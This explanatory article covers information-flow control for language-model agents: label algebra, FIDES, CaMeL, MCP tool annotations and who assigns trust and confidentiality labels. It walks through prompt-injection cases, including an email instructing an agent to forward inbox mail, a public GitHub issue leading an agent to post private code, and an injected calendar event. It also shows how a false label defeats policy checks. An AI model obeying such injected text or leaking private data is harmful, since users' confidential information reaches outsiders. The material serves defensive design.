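# Who assigns trust and confidentiality labels in information-flow control for LLM agents

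## How labels decide what an agent may do

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by calling tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, read a web page, edit a file or send a message. The program gives the model the conversation so far, and the model either requests a tool call or gives a final answer. If it requests a call, the program runs it, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again.

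Information-flow control is one way to secure such an agent. Software outside the model labels data, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and checks them before an action goes ahead. Dorothy Denning published the method's mathematical form in 1976. *SPA* (2026), an agent design, traces one half of the method to the Bell–LaPadula model, which keeps secrets from unauthorised readers, and the other to the Biba model, which keeps unreliable data away from decisions that need reliable data.

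### Strangers' text and private data in one context

An agent that handles email reads messages from anyone who knows the address. These messages enter the same context (the text from which the model produces its next output) as the user's request and private files. A stranger can therefore send an email telling the agent to forward the newest message in the inbox to an outside address, and the model may comply. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

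SQL injection looks similar to prompt injection, but programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the data so that the database engine never executes the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data. He advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

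Training a model to ignore embedded instructions, or running a classifier over incoming text, lowers the odds of a successful attack, but these defences can still fail. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study whose attacks beat one pair of such defences every time and twelve others about as easily. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from a group spanning Google, NVIDIA and several universities, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, the way an operating system treats a process, and having a small body of trusted software enforce the rules from outside. If that software uses information-flow control, the labels must be correct too.

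### Two kinds of label and the rule for combining them

An integrity label, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), marks whether data may influence actions. A confidentiality label marks who may read the data. The simplest version is a level, public or private. A finer version is a set of permitted readers, so an email from Priya to Alex is labeled {Alex, Priya}. The two kinds of label vary independently. A search of the public web returns public, untrusted data, while a search of a company database returns confidential and usually trusted data.

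Labels also have an order, from less to more restrictive. In the notation of Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper that introduced an agent design called FIDES, a ⊑ b means that label b is at least as restrictive as label a:

- T ⊑ U
- public ⊑ private
- R₁ ⊑ R₂ exactly when R₂ ⊆ R₁ (fewer readers make a stricter label)

When an agent derives something new from two pieces of data, the result takes the mildest label that is at least as strict as both. This is the join, written ⊔:

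- T ⊔ U = U
- public ⊔ private = private
- R₁ ⊔ R₂ = R₁ ∩ R₂
- for whole labels, (i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Data combined from several sources is untrusted if any of the sources is untrusted, and a person may read it only if they may read every source. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

Other papers write the same rule with the order reversed, but get the same results. *APPA* (2026) combines labels as (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)), where t is a trust rank that can only fall. *Kairos* (2026) places untrusted below trusted and takes the lower of the two.

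In an ordinary program, an analyst can follow a value from variable to variable. No one can yet do this reliably inside a language model, where any part of the input may have shaped any part of the output. Costa and colleagues therefore use a blunt rule that gives each model output the join of the labels on everything the model read. The context label is the running join over the whole conversation. Ordinary reading can make this label stricter but never looser, which becomes a serious practical problem over a long task.

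### One cycle of enforcement

The planner is the language model that chooses the tool calls. A sink is a tool that changes something or sends data out, and each sink has a policy that specifies which labels it accepts. One pass through the loop in FIDES runs as follows.

1. The system message and the user's request normally carry the mildest label, (T, public), and the context label starts there.
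2. A tool returns data with labels attached. One label can cover the whole result, or each field can have its own, so that an email's timestamp counts as trusted and its body does not.
3. The agent program adds the result to the conversation and joins its label into the context label.
4. The planner proposes a tool call. The call, along with any argument the planner wrote itself, inherits the context label.
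5. A policy engine, which is ordinary deterministic software, compares those labels with the policy on the tool.
6. The program runs the call, blocks it, or puts it to a person for approval. If the call runs, its result and anything it writes to storage take the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and the stored data it read. A detour through a file does not wash a label off.

Step 5 does not depend on the planner's judgement. An injected instruction may well lead the planner to propose a malicious call, but the check uses labels, not text, so persuasive wording does not help the attacker pass it.

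Costa and colleagues define two basic policies for sinks. Kolluri and colleagues, mostly the same team at Microsoft, later named these policies trusted action and permitted flow.

- **Trusted action:** the call may run only if the planner proposed it in a context whose integrity label is T. A stricter version also requires T on some or all of the arguments.
- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data with reader set S to recipients R may run only if R ⊆ S, that is, only if every recipient may already read the data.

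Permitted flow alone does not prevent prompt injection. A hostile email could make the agent send Alex's colleagues a pointless message if they are allowed to read its contents, so the policy only limits the damage. Trusted action alone lets private data leave, but only while no untrusted text has reached the planner, when the release presumably reflects what the user asked for. For sinks that send data out, Kolluri and colleagues accept a call that satisfies either policy. This rule allows a form of declassification, the deliberate release of data to readers whom its label excludes. The declassification is *robust* because an attacker's text cannot trigger it. Requiring both policies is safer but blocks more calls.

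### The sales email and the public issue

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post by the engineers who built an experimental version into GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, works through a case with no attacker in it. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered messages in an inbox. One of them, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the numbers but has no clearance to see them early. Once the agent has read both, the reader set of its context is

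{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

and anything the planner now writes inherits that label. Permitted flow for a reply to Marco requires {Marco} ⊆ {Alex}, which is false, so the agent may not send the reply unasked. Had Priya copied Marco in, her email would have carried {Alex, Priya, Marco}, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the reply could have gone out on its own.

The draft's content does not affect its label. A reply promising Marco an answer next week gets the same label, {Alex}, as one that quotes the figures.

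Integrity labels also matter here, though less obviously. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a chat channel allows any call made in a trusted context and any call whose recipients may all read the content. It requires the user's approval for any other call. If a similar policy covered the reply to Marco, and both emails were labelled trusted because they came from colleagues, the agent would send the reply, including the sales figures, without asking Alex. If either email were labelled untrusted, Alex would see a prompt first.

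The other case involves an attacker. A developer uses an agent that has access to both a public and a private code repository on GitHub. A stranger opens an issue (a public request or bug report) in the public repository, asking for information from the private one to be posted as a comment. The agent reads the issue, fetches the private material and posts it publicly, and the developer is authorized to make each of these calls. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this kind of attack on GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard by which agents connect to tool servers. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported that the researchers found no flaw in the server's code and attributed the problem to the architecture.

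Labels register the combination. The issue enters as (U, public) and the private code as (T, private), so the context becomes

(U, public) ⊔ (T, private) = (U, private)

Posting a public comment now fails both policies because the context is untrusted and the public is not among the permitted readers. An agent that stays inside the public repository keeps the label (U, public), so it can comment under permitted flow. An agent that stays inside private repositories keeps the label (T, private), so it can act under trusted action.

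### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

The drawback of this cycle is that one email from a stranger makes the context untrusted, which blocks every sink that requires a trusted action for the rest of the task. The remedy is to let the agent handle the email without letting the planner read it.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between a planner and a quarantined model that has no tools, with ordinary software passing data between them. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the software fetches the email, stores it as $VAR1, and gives the planner only that name. The planner instructs the software to have $VAR1 summarised. The software passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2. The planner then instructs the software to display $VAR2 to the user. Because the planner never receives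 the text of the email or the summary, an injection in the email can spoil the summary but cannot call a tool. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner defeats the protection.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out that the pattern is a special case of information-flow control. Labels allow a less drastic version. FIDES hides a field only if its label is stricter than the current context label, so the planner can still read trusted fields. When the planner passes a variable to a tool, the software fills in the content together with its own label. A single call can then have a trusted origin, a trusted recipient and an untrusted message body. If the user asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a named colleague on Slack, the request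 alone determines the tools and the recipient, so no email can redirect the message. A malicious email could still make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

If the user wants a calendar event created only when an email proposes a meeting, the planner has to learn something about the email before it can choose the next step. FIDES lets the quarantined model answer in a fixed format, here yes or no, and records the format in the label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would refuse untrusted free text, because the attacker controls at most one bit. This is a small built-in endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. An attacker who can force a "yes" still gets an event into the calendar, with details drawn from the same email. If the task needs more than one bit, the planner can read the variable's full contents, but this makes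 its context untrusted.

### What AgentDojo tests

Most figures for these designs come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four environments: an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and online banking. Its creators wrote 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and a set of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same environment gave 629 security cases. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairings. The attack text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, in an email body or a web page. After the agent finishes, a program inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see what happened. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model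 as the judge because a successful injection might fool it too.

The benchmark measures three things: the share of user tasks an agent completes without an attack, the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without adversarial side effects, and the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on the benchmark with GPT-4o, a model long since superseded. Excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged, 152 injections succeeded against a plain agent without policy checks, and none succeeded with the checks on. FIDES with its checks off let 21 through, because the planner could still open a variable and act on its contents. So the checks provided the security, and hiding data in variables mostly restored usefulness. With checks on, the plain agent completed 20% of Slack tasks and FIDES 47.6%; in banking the figures were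 37.5% and 52.5%. The plain agent did better in travel, with 73% against 41% for FIDES, because many travel tools may run in an untrusted context and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables.

The zero depends on labels that Costa and colleagues added themselves, because AgentDojo has none. For integrity, they marked as untrusted every data field that at least one of the benchmark's own attacks targets. This is a reasonable way to test enforcement by itself, but it shows only that the checks hold when whoever assigns the labels knows in advance where every attack will arrive, which nobody labelling a real mailbox knows.

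### What the proofs take as given

The mathematical guarantee has the same condition built in. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions, d₁ and d₂, of the data that the agent's tools can reach, identical in everything public and different in what is private. Let g be the combined effect of the actions the agent took. Then

if d₁ =ₚ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₚ g(d₂)

where =ₚ means "agree on all public items". Private data never flows directly into public places. The property does not cover what an observer infers from the agent's choice of actions: someone who sees a calendar event appear can guess that an email proposed a meeting. Timing is outside the model too. A stronger property, non-interference, would cover the choice of actions, but Costa and colleagues judge it too restrictive, since it would essentially bar an agent that has read anything private from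 calling any tool that might write to a public place.

"Public" in this theorem means *labelled* public. If someone labels a secret public by mistake, the agent can publish it and the theorem still holds. Kolluri and colleagues state that the guarantee against prompt injection holds when the data has appropriate labels and the policies are correct.

The combining rule computes every label except the first one on each piece of data. If Priya's email is labelled as readable by everyone, the intersection becomes {Alex, Marco}, and Marco gets the sales figures without any check failing. If the stranger's issue is labelled as trusted, the context is (T, private), trusted action holds, and the private code appears in a public comment. A wrong label from the label source, the party or program that gives data its first label, can therefore defeat every check that depends on it. *Kairos* takes first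 labels from a policy that someone must write in advance, covering each sensitive location and each party. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but concede that people may have shared it more widely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, treats labelling as something done by a person or by something a person configured. Designers also disagree about whether to trust tools, which matters because in many designs the tool attaches the label. Costa and colleagues and Kolluri and colleagues assume that tools can be trusted, while *APPA* puts responses from unvetted third-party tools outside the trusted part of the system.

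Someone also has to decide which tools are sinks and what each will accept. When Kolluri and colleagues tested a web-browsing agent, they required a trusted action for clicking and typing. They set no policy on hovering or scrolling because they assumed an attacker could not exploit those on the two sites in the test. That assumption may well be right, but enforcing the policy correctly cannot confirm it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists as an open research problem how to check that a policy captures what people intended.

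Labels still can't account for exceptions. The reply to Marco fails permitted flow whether Alex is about to make a mistake or Priya has just agreed by phone that Marco can have the numbers. The labels are identical in both cases, so a person has to decide.

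## Labels written by tool authors

A tool's author usually knows more about the data the tool returns than anyone else who could label it. The author of a mail tool knows which account it reads, and knows that the mail system sets the timestamp and the sender writes the body. Someone who writes a tool for posting to a channel knows where the text goes. The planner can't reliably infer any of this from the returned text.

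GitHub labels the results of its own MCP server, which agents use to read repositories and open issues. The documentation of its labelling code on pkg.go.dev, the public index of Go packages, lists 17 functions, 13 of them new in version 1.3.0. Each returns an integrity label and a confidentiality label for one kind of result. The confidentiality label often follows the repository's visibility, but labelling some results requires knowledge that an outsider would probably lack.

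| Result | Integrity | Confidentiality | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of automated builds | untrusted | same as repository | Logs repeat text from outsiders' code and from downloaded packages |
| List of collaborators | trusted | always private | GitHub maintains the list, and only people with write access may see it |
| Releases | trusted | private if the repository is private or any release is a draft | Only people with write access publish releases or see drafts |
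| The user's own profile | trusted | private | It includes counts of the user's private repositories |
| Security alerts | untrusted | always private | Alerts quote suspect code and sometimes the leaked secret itself |

Even here, mistakes are easy to make. The documentation of a more general function for repository metadata still includes releases and collaborator lists among the items that take their confidentiality from the repository. A programmer who called that function on a draft release in a public repository would label the draft public.

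Microsoft and GitHub also describe the labels on issues in private repositories differently. Microsoft, whose engineers worked with GitHub on these labels, describes such issues as trusted. GitHub's documentation lists issues as untrusted in all repositories, because an attacker might control their text. Microsoft's post may be simplified or describe an earlier version. But if a sink accepts either trusted action or permitted flow, only Microsoft's label would let an agent that has read a private issue post its contents publicly without asking.

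### Four hints about behaviour

Most tool authors have only the standard tool annotations of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which describe what a tool does and have no field for who may read its output. The protocol's March 2025 revision introduced these annotations, which a server sends along with each tool's name and description. They consist of a display title and four yes-or-no hints.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
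|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite, and not merely add | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | true |

The hints about destroying data and repeating calls safely matter only for tools that are not read-only. The defaults are pessimistic, so a tool without annotations counts as one that writes, may destroy data, is unsafe to call repeatedly and interacts with external systems.

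Some clients (the agent programs that connect to servers) already act on the hints. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that Copilot in the VS Code editor skips its confirmation dialog for tools marked read-only and that Claude Code runs such tools in parallel. ChatGPT's developer mode shows a "READ" or "WRITE" badge.

Nothing in the protocol checks whether the hints are true, so an author can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes files. The schema therefore warns that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

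### What an unverifiable hint is worth

According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, MCP's designers debated how clients should treat untrusted annotations before adopting them. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what they could do with a flag known to be untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer, the Anthropic engineer who wrote the proposal, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. They agreed to call all annotations hints, tell clients to distrust them by default, and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

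The cautious defaults make Spahr-Summers' question harder to answer. If a client already treats an unannotated tool as dangerous, the only hints that change its behaviour are those that make it less cautious, by marking a tool as read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat or closed-world. A malicious author would forge these same hints, so the hints most useful to the client also do the most damage when they are false.

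The post also distinguishes hints, which are useful even if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which are useful only if they are true. According to the post, anything that needs a contract belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the running system. For example, a client can use readOnlyHint to choose a badge's colour, but guaranteeing that a tool cannot send data out requires network controls or a sandbox.

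By this test, integrity and confidentiality labels are contracts, because a single stranger's issue labelled as trusted can let private code into a public comment, however carefully the client enforces its policies. The post proposes graduated trust as a partial answer. A company that runs its own servers knows who wrote their annotations and can base policy on them, while annotations on a server downloaded from the internet are informative at best. This seems right, but the post acknowledges that most clients don't make this distinction and treat installing a server as a sign that the user trusts it.

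### Annotations for data: SEP-1913

The four hints describe tools, while information-flow control needs labels on data. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI proposed to add them in SEP-1913, *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations* (a SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is a formal request to change MCP). The proposal grew out of gaps the two companies met when running MCP in production. Morrow's own summary, posted under his account name on the page of a related proposal, SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, lists five annotations for results:

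- **sensitiveHint**, which takes the values low, medium and high according to gyorgy, in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*;
- **privateHint**, for private data;
- **openWorldHint**, the existing hint applied to returned data;
- **maliciousActivityHint**, for signs of an attack;
- **attribution**, for the data's origin.

Requests carry annotations too, so that the trust context travels with the next tool call. The values accumulate over a session. In Dumbris' account, sensitivity can rise but never fall, yes-or-no hints combine by union, and attribution accumulates. If s is the sensitivity so far, b any of the yes-or-no hints and A the set of origins, a new result with values s′, b′ and A′ updates them as

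- s ← max(s, s′)
- b ← b or b′
- A ← A ∪ A′

This is the join again, applied to each field separately. A client could then refuse to send data marked private to a tool marked open-world. But none of the five fields lists permitted readers, so a client could not tell from them that Alex may see Priya's sales figures but Marco may not.

Unlike the older hints, these annotations make the client stricter when they mark a result as sensitive or private, so a client can accept the mark whoever wrote it. A false mark causes some needless prompts, but a missing mark is dangerous, and the proposal cannot force an author to add one. As gyorgy argues, a server that puts false information in its list of tools can do so just as easily in the new fields.

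Morrow's summary also provides for annotations on single items in a mixed result, such as a list of search hits. GitHub's labelling code instead gives the whole list one label, which is private if any matched repository is private. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, this is because the result arrives as one payload, and once the items share the agent's context, the agent can copy any combination of them anywhere. A "public" label on one hit could lead the client to release it even though it had arrived alongside private data. The documentation adds that labels on single items would be useful if the enforcement software could keep the items apart, as FIDES does by storing fields in variables. The right level of detail therefore depends on the client, which the tool's author doesn't choose.

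Morrow wrote SEP-1862, *Tool Resolution*, to fix a related problem with fixed hints. A tool called `manage_files` that can both read and delete has to carry `destructiveHint: true` even when it only reads, because its single annotation must cover the worst case. Under SEP-1862, the client would first send the intended arguments to the server, which would return annotations for that particular call. Here too, only the tool's author knows how the arguments change what the tool does, and the client has to trust the author.

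SEP-1913 was still a draft in April 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*. The charter founded the interest group that reviews such proposals and can only recommend changes. The protocol version dated July 28, 2026 defines none of the fields that SEP-1913 proposed for tool annotations and tool results. A later copy of the charter on the Model Context Protocol site still lists as an open question whether tool responses should carry annotations at all.

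### Microsoft's labels in MCP metadata

MCP lets anyone attach extra data to a message in a field called _meta, and clients can ignore keys they don't support. Microsoft's 2026 prototype puts labels there, in both tool calls and results, which requires no change to the standard. Each label has an address in JSONPath, a notation for pointing at one part of a structured message. The root, $, refers to the whole message, and $.arguments.content refers to the text that a call is about to send. A label on one part covers everything nested inside it, and an enclosing part with no label of its own takes on the labels of the parts inside it.

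In the post's example, a call sends an announcement to a Teams channel. The whole call is labeled (untrusted, public) because the planner proposed it in a context that included untrusted text. The announcement's text has its own label, trusted and readable by two named users. This combination can arise when the software fills in the text from a variable that the planner never opened.

Because the call is untrusted, Microsoft's sample policy for chat channels depends on who may read the content. The policy engine fetches the channel's members from the Teams server and compares them with the content's two permitted readers. If any member is not a permitted reader, the user sees a prompt with the IDs of the people who would newly learn the content. A label that covered only the whole message could not support this check, because it would lose the content's reader list.

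To bring an ordinary server into this scheme, someone has to write three things for each tool in Microsoft's gateway, a program that sits between agent and server and adds what the server lacks:

1. An output schema, which names the fields in the tool's results. If a tool returns one block of text, there is no field for a label to point at.
2. A labelling function in Python, which computes the labels of the result from the labels of the arguments.
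3. A policy in Rego, a language for access rules, or a choice from the built-in policies.

The first two require the kind of knowledge that a tool's author has. The engineers supplied them for selected tools in Microsoft's own mail and chat servers. GitHub's server itself attaches one label to each whole result when a user turns the feature on. These tools are a small part of what an agent might use, and the experimental support in Copilot's command-line agent does not extend to other MCP servers.

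A server may also advertise the policy for its own tools. This makes sense for a company's own chat server, whose author knows how to look up a channel's members. With an unknown server, the author who benefits from a call would also write the rule that permits it.

### Rough labels from existing hints

Where nobody has written labelling functions, Microsoft proposes deriving cautious substitutes from the four hints. A read-only, closed-world tool may always run. A read-only, open-world tool may run only when all its arguments are public, because a tool such as web search sends its query to an outside company. A destructive tool may always require the user's review. The client assumes that every argument may have flowed into a tool's output. It labels output from open-world tools untrusted and output from tools that require a login private.

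These rules depend on hints that fit the purpose poorly. openWorldHint covers both reading strangers' text and sending data out, which Dumbris calls two fundamentally different risks. The boundary of the "open world" also varies, and the Model Context Protocol post notes that "external" might mean anything beyond the local machine or anything beyond a company's network. A tool author who regards a company's mail store as a closed domain could mark a mailbox search closed-world in good faith, and the rule would then fail to mark strangers' emails as untrusted.

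The login rule, by contrast, makes some labels too strict. An agent that reads a public issue through its user's GitHub account would get the label (untrusted, private), whereas GitHub's own function returns (untrusted, public). The agent then couldn't comment on that issue without approval. Rough labels like this may be safe, but they bring back the approval prompts that information-flow control was meant to remove.

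### Why most authors don't bother

Tool authors do the work of labelling, but the benefit goes mainly to users of clients that check labels, and a server works without annotations. Dumbris, who develops a proxy for MCP servers and so has a stake in the issue, says that authors skip annotations because most clients ignore them, and client makers don't build on annotations because most servers lack them. Users add little pressure. Only about 17% turn on GitHub's mode that limits its tools to the read-only ones.

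The Model Context Protocol post adds that developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while companies want more annotations than exist. This difference may explain who has done the labelling so far. GitHub and Microsoft each build both clients and servers, so they benefit from their own labels. A small weather server's developer lacks that incentive, and full information-flow labels require much more than MCP's four hints. IBM Research observes that information-flow systems typically rely on manual labels, so some researchers have turned to programs that infer them.

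### The lethal trifecta

Even a diligent tool author doesn't know which other tools the user has installed. In June 2025 Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who controls one piece of that content can have the agent fetch the private data and send it out. An agent with a database reader, a web scraper and an email sender is open to this attack, even though each tool is unremarkable on its own.

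The Model Context Protocol post describes an attack that researchers demonstrated with a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The attacker put instructions in a calendar event's description, and the agent could carry them out with the code tool. The calendar server's author could have labelled event descriptions untrusted but had no control over the code tool, which in other agents is built in rather than provided through MCP. The code tool's author would have trouble labelling it, because what the tool reads and where it sends data depend on the command it gets.

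Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for Cross-Boundary Data Propagation in Multi-Server MCP Agents*, built a benchmark for cases in which an agent copies credentials from one server to another with no attacker present. They attribute the spread to how a workflow connects the tools. Permission to read in one place and permission to write in another are each harmless alone, but together they let the agent copy a password across.

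Hints on a single tool can't capture this combination, but labels on data partly can, because the client combines them. The calendar's author only has to label the description untrusted. The trifecta occurs when a context labelled (untrusted, private) meets an outward sink, and the sink's policy can stop the call, as in the GitHub case. This protection still requires each author to label their own part correctly, because one missing "untrusted" label anywhere in the session can hide one of the three conditions.

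### Deriving labels from hazards

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing optional hints with required ones, which developers would choose using System-Theoretic Process Analysis. This method, from aviation and other high-risk fields, looks for accidents that arise from interactions between parts that each work as intended. The developer lists everyone the agent affects, what each of them values, and how each could suffer a loss. The developer then identifies the behaviours that could cause a loss, writes requirements based on them, and turns those requirements into rules that software can check.

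Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the participants. There is no attacker, and every tool does its job. The analysis yields two rules:

- Event details are private to people not attending the event, anything derived from them is at least as private, and an email must exclude whatever is private from its recipient.
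- After changing an event, the agent must email every attendee.

To make such rules enforceable, Doshi and colleagues would require every MCP server to declare at least the capabilities of its tools, the confidentiality of its data and the trust level of its outputs. A tag can also be "unsure", for example when a server can't determine whether an event title contains personal information. The client then asks the user before sending the title anywhere.

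The example also shows the limits of a tool author's knowledge. The calendar tool's author knows which field holds the title but not that this particular title reveals an illness, so the safe choice is to label every title private. The two rules then conflict if the client uses a context label. Once the agent has read the appointment, everything it writes is private to the user, including an email that only asks to move the meeting to three o'clock, yet the second rule requires that email. Doshi and colleagues suggest removing unrelated events from the agent's context before it writes, allowing preapproved templates, or asking the user.

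Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic and searching all its possible runs up to a set length. Without the rules, the search quickly found runs in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants. This is evidence that the rules are consistent and don't block everything, but not that they would work on real servers, because the model assumes that all labels are correct. If labels are compulsory, a careless tool author also has a reason to fill in whatever will be accepted. Doshi and colleagues expect companies to be able to trust the labels on their in-house tools, and propose trusted vendors or certification for tools on the open market.

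### Signed statements about servers

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) comes closest to such a certificate among the working systems. It describes an addition to MCP built for Enclawed, the agent software made by Metere's company. Metere wanted an agent to use Google's Gmail server without exposing every tool that server might offer, such as a command to delete all messages.

The server publishes a short document with its identity and a clearance, the most sensitive level of data it may handle. Someone the user's organisation trusts signs the document in advance. Before any tool runs, the client checks that the signing key is on its own fixed list, that the key's holder may vouch for that level, that the signature matches, and that the document covers the address it has connected to. It also requires

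rank(server's clearance) ≥ rank(level the call needs)

where higher ranks are more sensitive. Passing these checks admits the server but not all its tools. The client keeps its own list of permitted tools for each server and refuses any other, whatever the server advertises. In the stricter of the software's two versions a failed check blocks the connection, and in the other it produces a warning.

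In Metere's tests, a language model generated 27,025 distinct tool names designed to get past the list and 14,378 distinct forged documents. The client refused all of them. The large numbers make this result look stronger than it is, because the first check compares names exactly and the second verifies a digital signature, which a model without the key cannot produce. A smaller set of attacks was more informative because it exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which did not tie a document to the server's address.

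Google publishes no such document, so for Gmail, the case that started the project, the client skips the clearance check and relies on a signed add-on and a tool list that Enclawed wrote. The statement about the server comes from the operator's side, and the tool's author does not contribute to it.

A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since. Metere's clearance also concerns the data a server may receive, while an agent's first labels concern the data a server returns. He leaves it to other defences to handle a properly admitted server that misbehaves within its permitted tools. For example, a cleared mail server could label a stranger's message as trusted, and every signature would still verify.

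## Labels taken from data owners and their access lists

Data owners decide who may see their data whenever they share a document, address an email, add someone to a channel or make a repository private. Priya, for example, decided that her sales figures should go to Alex and not to Marco. The author of a mail tool can write code that finds a message's recipients, but the choice of recipients was Priya's. An agent can take confidentiality labels from owners' decisions, so nobody has to classify the data again. A document's label is the list of people who may open it, an email's is its sender and recipients, a channel's is its members, and a private repository's is its collaborators.

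An access list is also harder to manipulate than a model. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a privacy defence for personal assistants that uses email sender fields, document access lists and contact databases to determine who owns information. An outsider can disguise a request for private information as ordinary teamwork, which may mislead a model that has to judge what is sensitive, but the wording of the request can't change who sent an email or who may open a file.

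In tests on three benchmarks, FlowSeal let through at most 3.3% of the sensitive items. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of five prompt-based defences. These results depend partly on a separate model that compares outgoing text with the protected records. The main benchmark specifies in advance which items are sensitive, so the figures don't show how often sender fields and access lists would have identified the right items.

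### Origins and readers in CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 Google DeepMind design, attaches capabilities to every value an agent handles, recording where the value came from (its sources) and who may read it (its readers). The design builds on Willison's split between a planner and a quarantined model. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, the planner receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments' capabilities and allows or denies the call.

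*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of agents and information flow, writes a CaMeL label as a pair (S, R). S is the set of sources that have influenced the value, and R is either "unrestricted" or a set of named readers. When the agent combines two values, sources accumulate and readers drop out:

(S₁, R₁) ⊔ (S₂, R₂) = (S₁ ∪ S₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

The reader half works as it did for Priya's email. The source half records where the data came from, rather than just marking it trusted or untrusted, so each policy can decide which origins to accept. *Language-Based Agent Control* tested a policy of this kind, though with a different mechanism. Its agent could write a bibliography entry only if the entry came from DBLP, a database of computer science papers, so nobody had to judge whether any particular web page was trustworthy. Over 100 tasks, an ordinary agent with web search got the authors,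 year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while the restricted agent made no such errors in 925.

The origin of some data can be determined before an agent runs. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a plan that reads a Slack channel, asks the quarantined model to extract Bob's address from the messages, and sends him "Meeting at 3pm". Their extension ranks origins from best to worst as trusted, user, untrusted and quarantined model, and anything derived from several inputs takes the worst rank among them. The channel's messages are untrusted, the extracted address ranks lower still, and the text "Meeting at 3pm" is trusted because the planner wrote it into the program. A policy that requires a trusted recipient can therefore reject the plan before the agent reads any messages. Reader sets can't be determined until the program runs, because they depend on which document the agent fetches.

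Someone also has to write the code that turns an access list into a set of readers. *The LLMbda Calculus* includes label definitions for its AgentDojo examples. Nikolaou and colleagues include the rules for assigning origins in the security configuration. The owner decides who may read an email, but a programmer decides whether the label includes people in the Bcc line and whether a mailing list counts as one reader or as all its current members. The label can therefore be wrong because of the programmer's choices, even when the owner made no mistake.

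### What a private repository says about trust

GitHub's MCP server bases both the trust label and the confidentiality label on a repository's visibility. According to Microsoft's summary, it labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted.

The confidentiality label has a firm basis because GitHub itself enforces who may open a private repository. The client receives only the word "private" as the label. According to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the documentation for version 1.0.5 of the labelling code, the client looks up the actual readers through GitHub's interface when data is about to leave. A collaborator who has lost access therefore no longer counts as a permitted reader, even if the agent fetched the file before they lost it.

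The label (untrusted, public) seems slightly too permissive for a search that finds nothing. The rationale is that an empty result leaks no repository data, but if an agent searches a company's private repositories for a customer's name and finds nothing, the name's absence may also be confidential.

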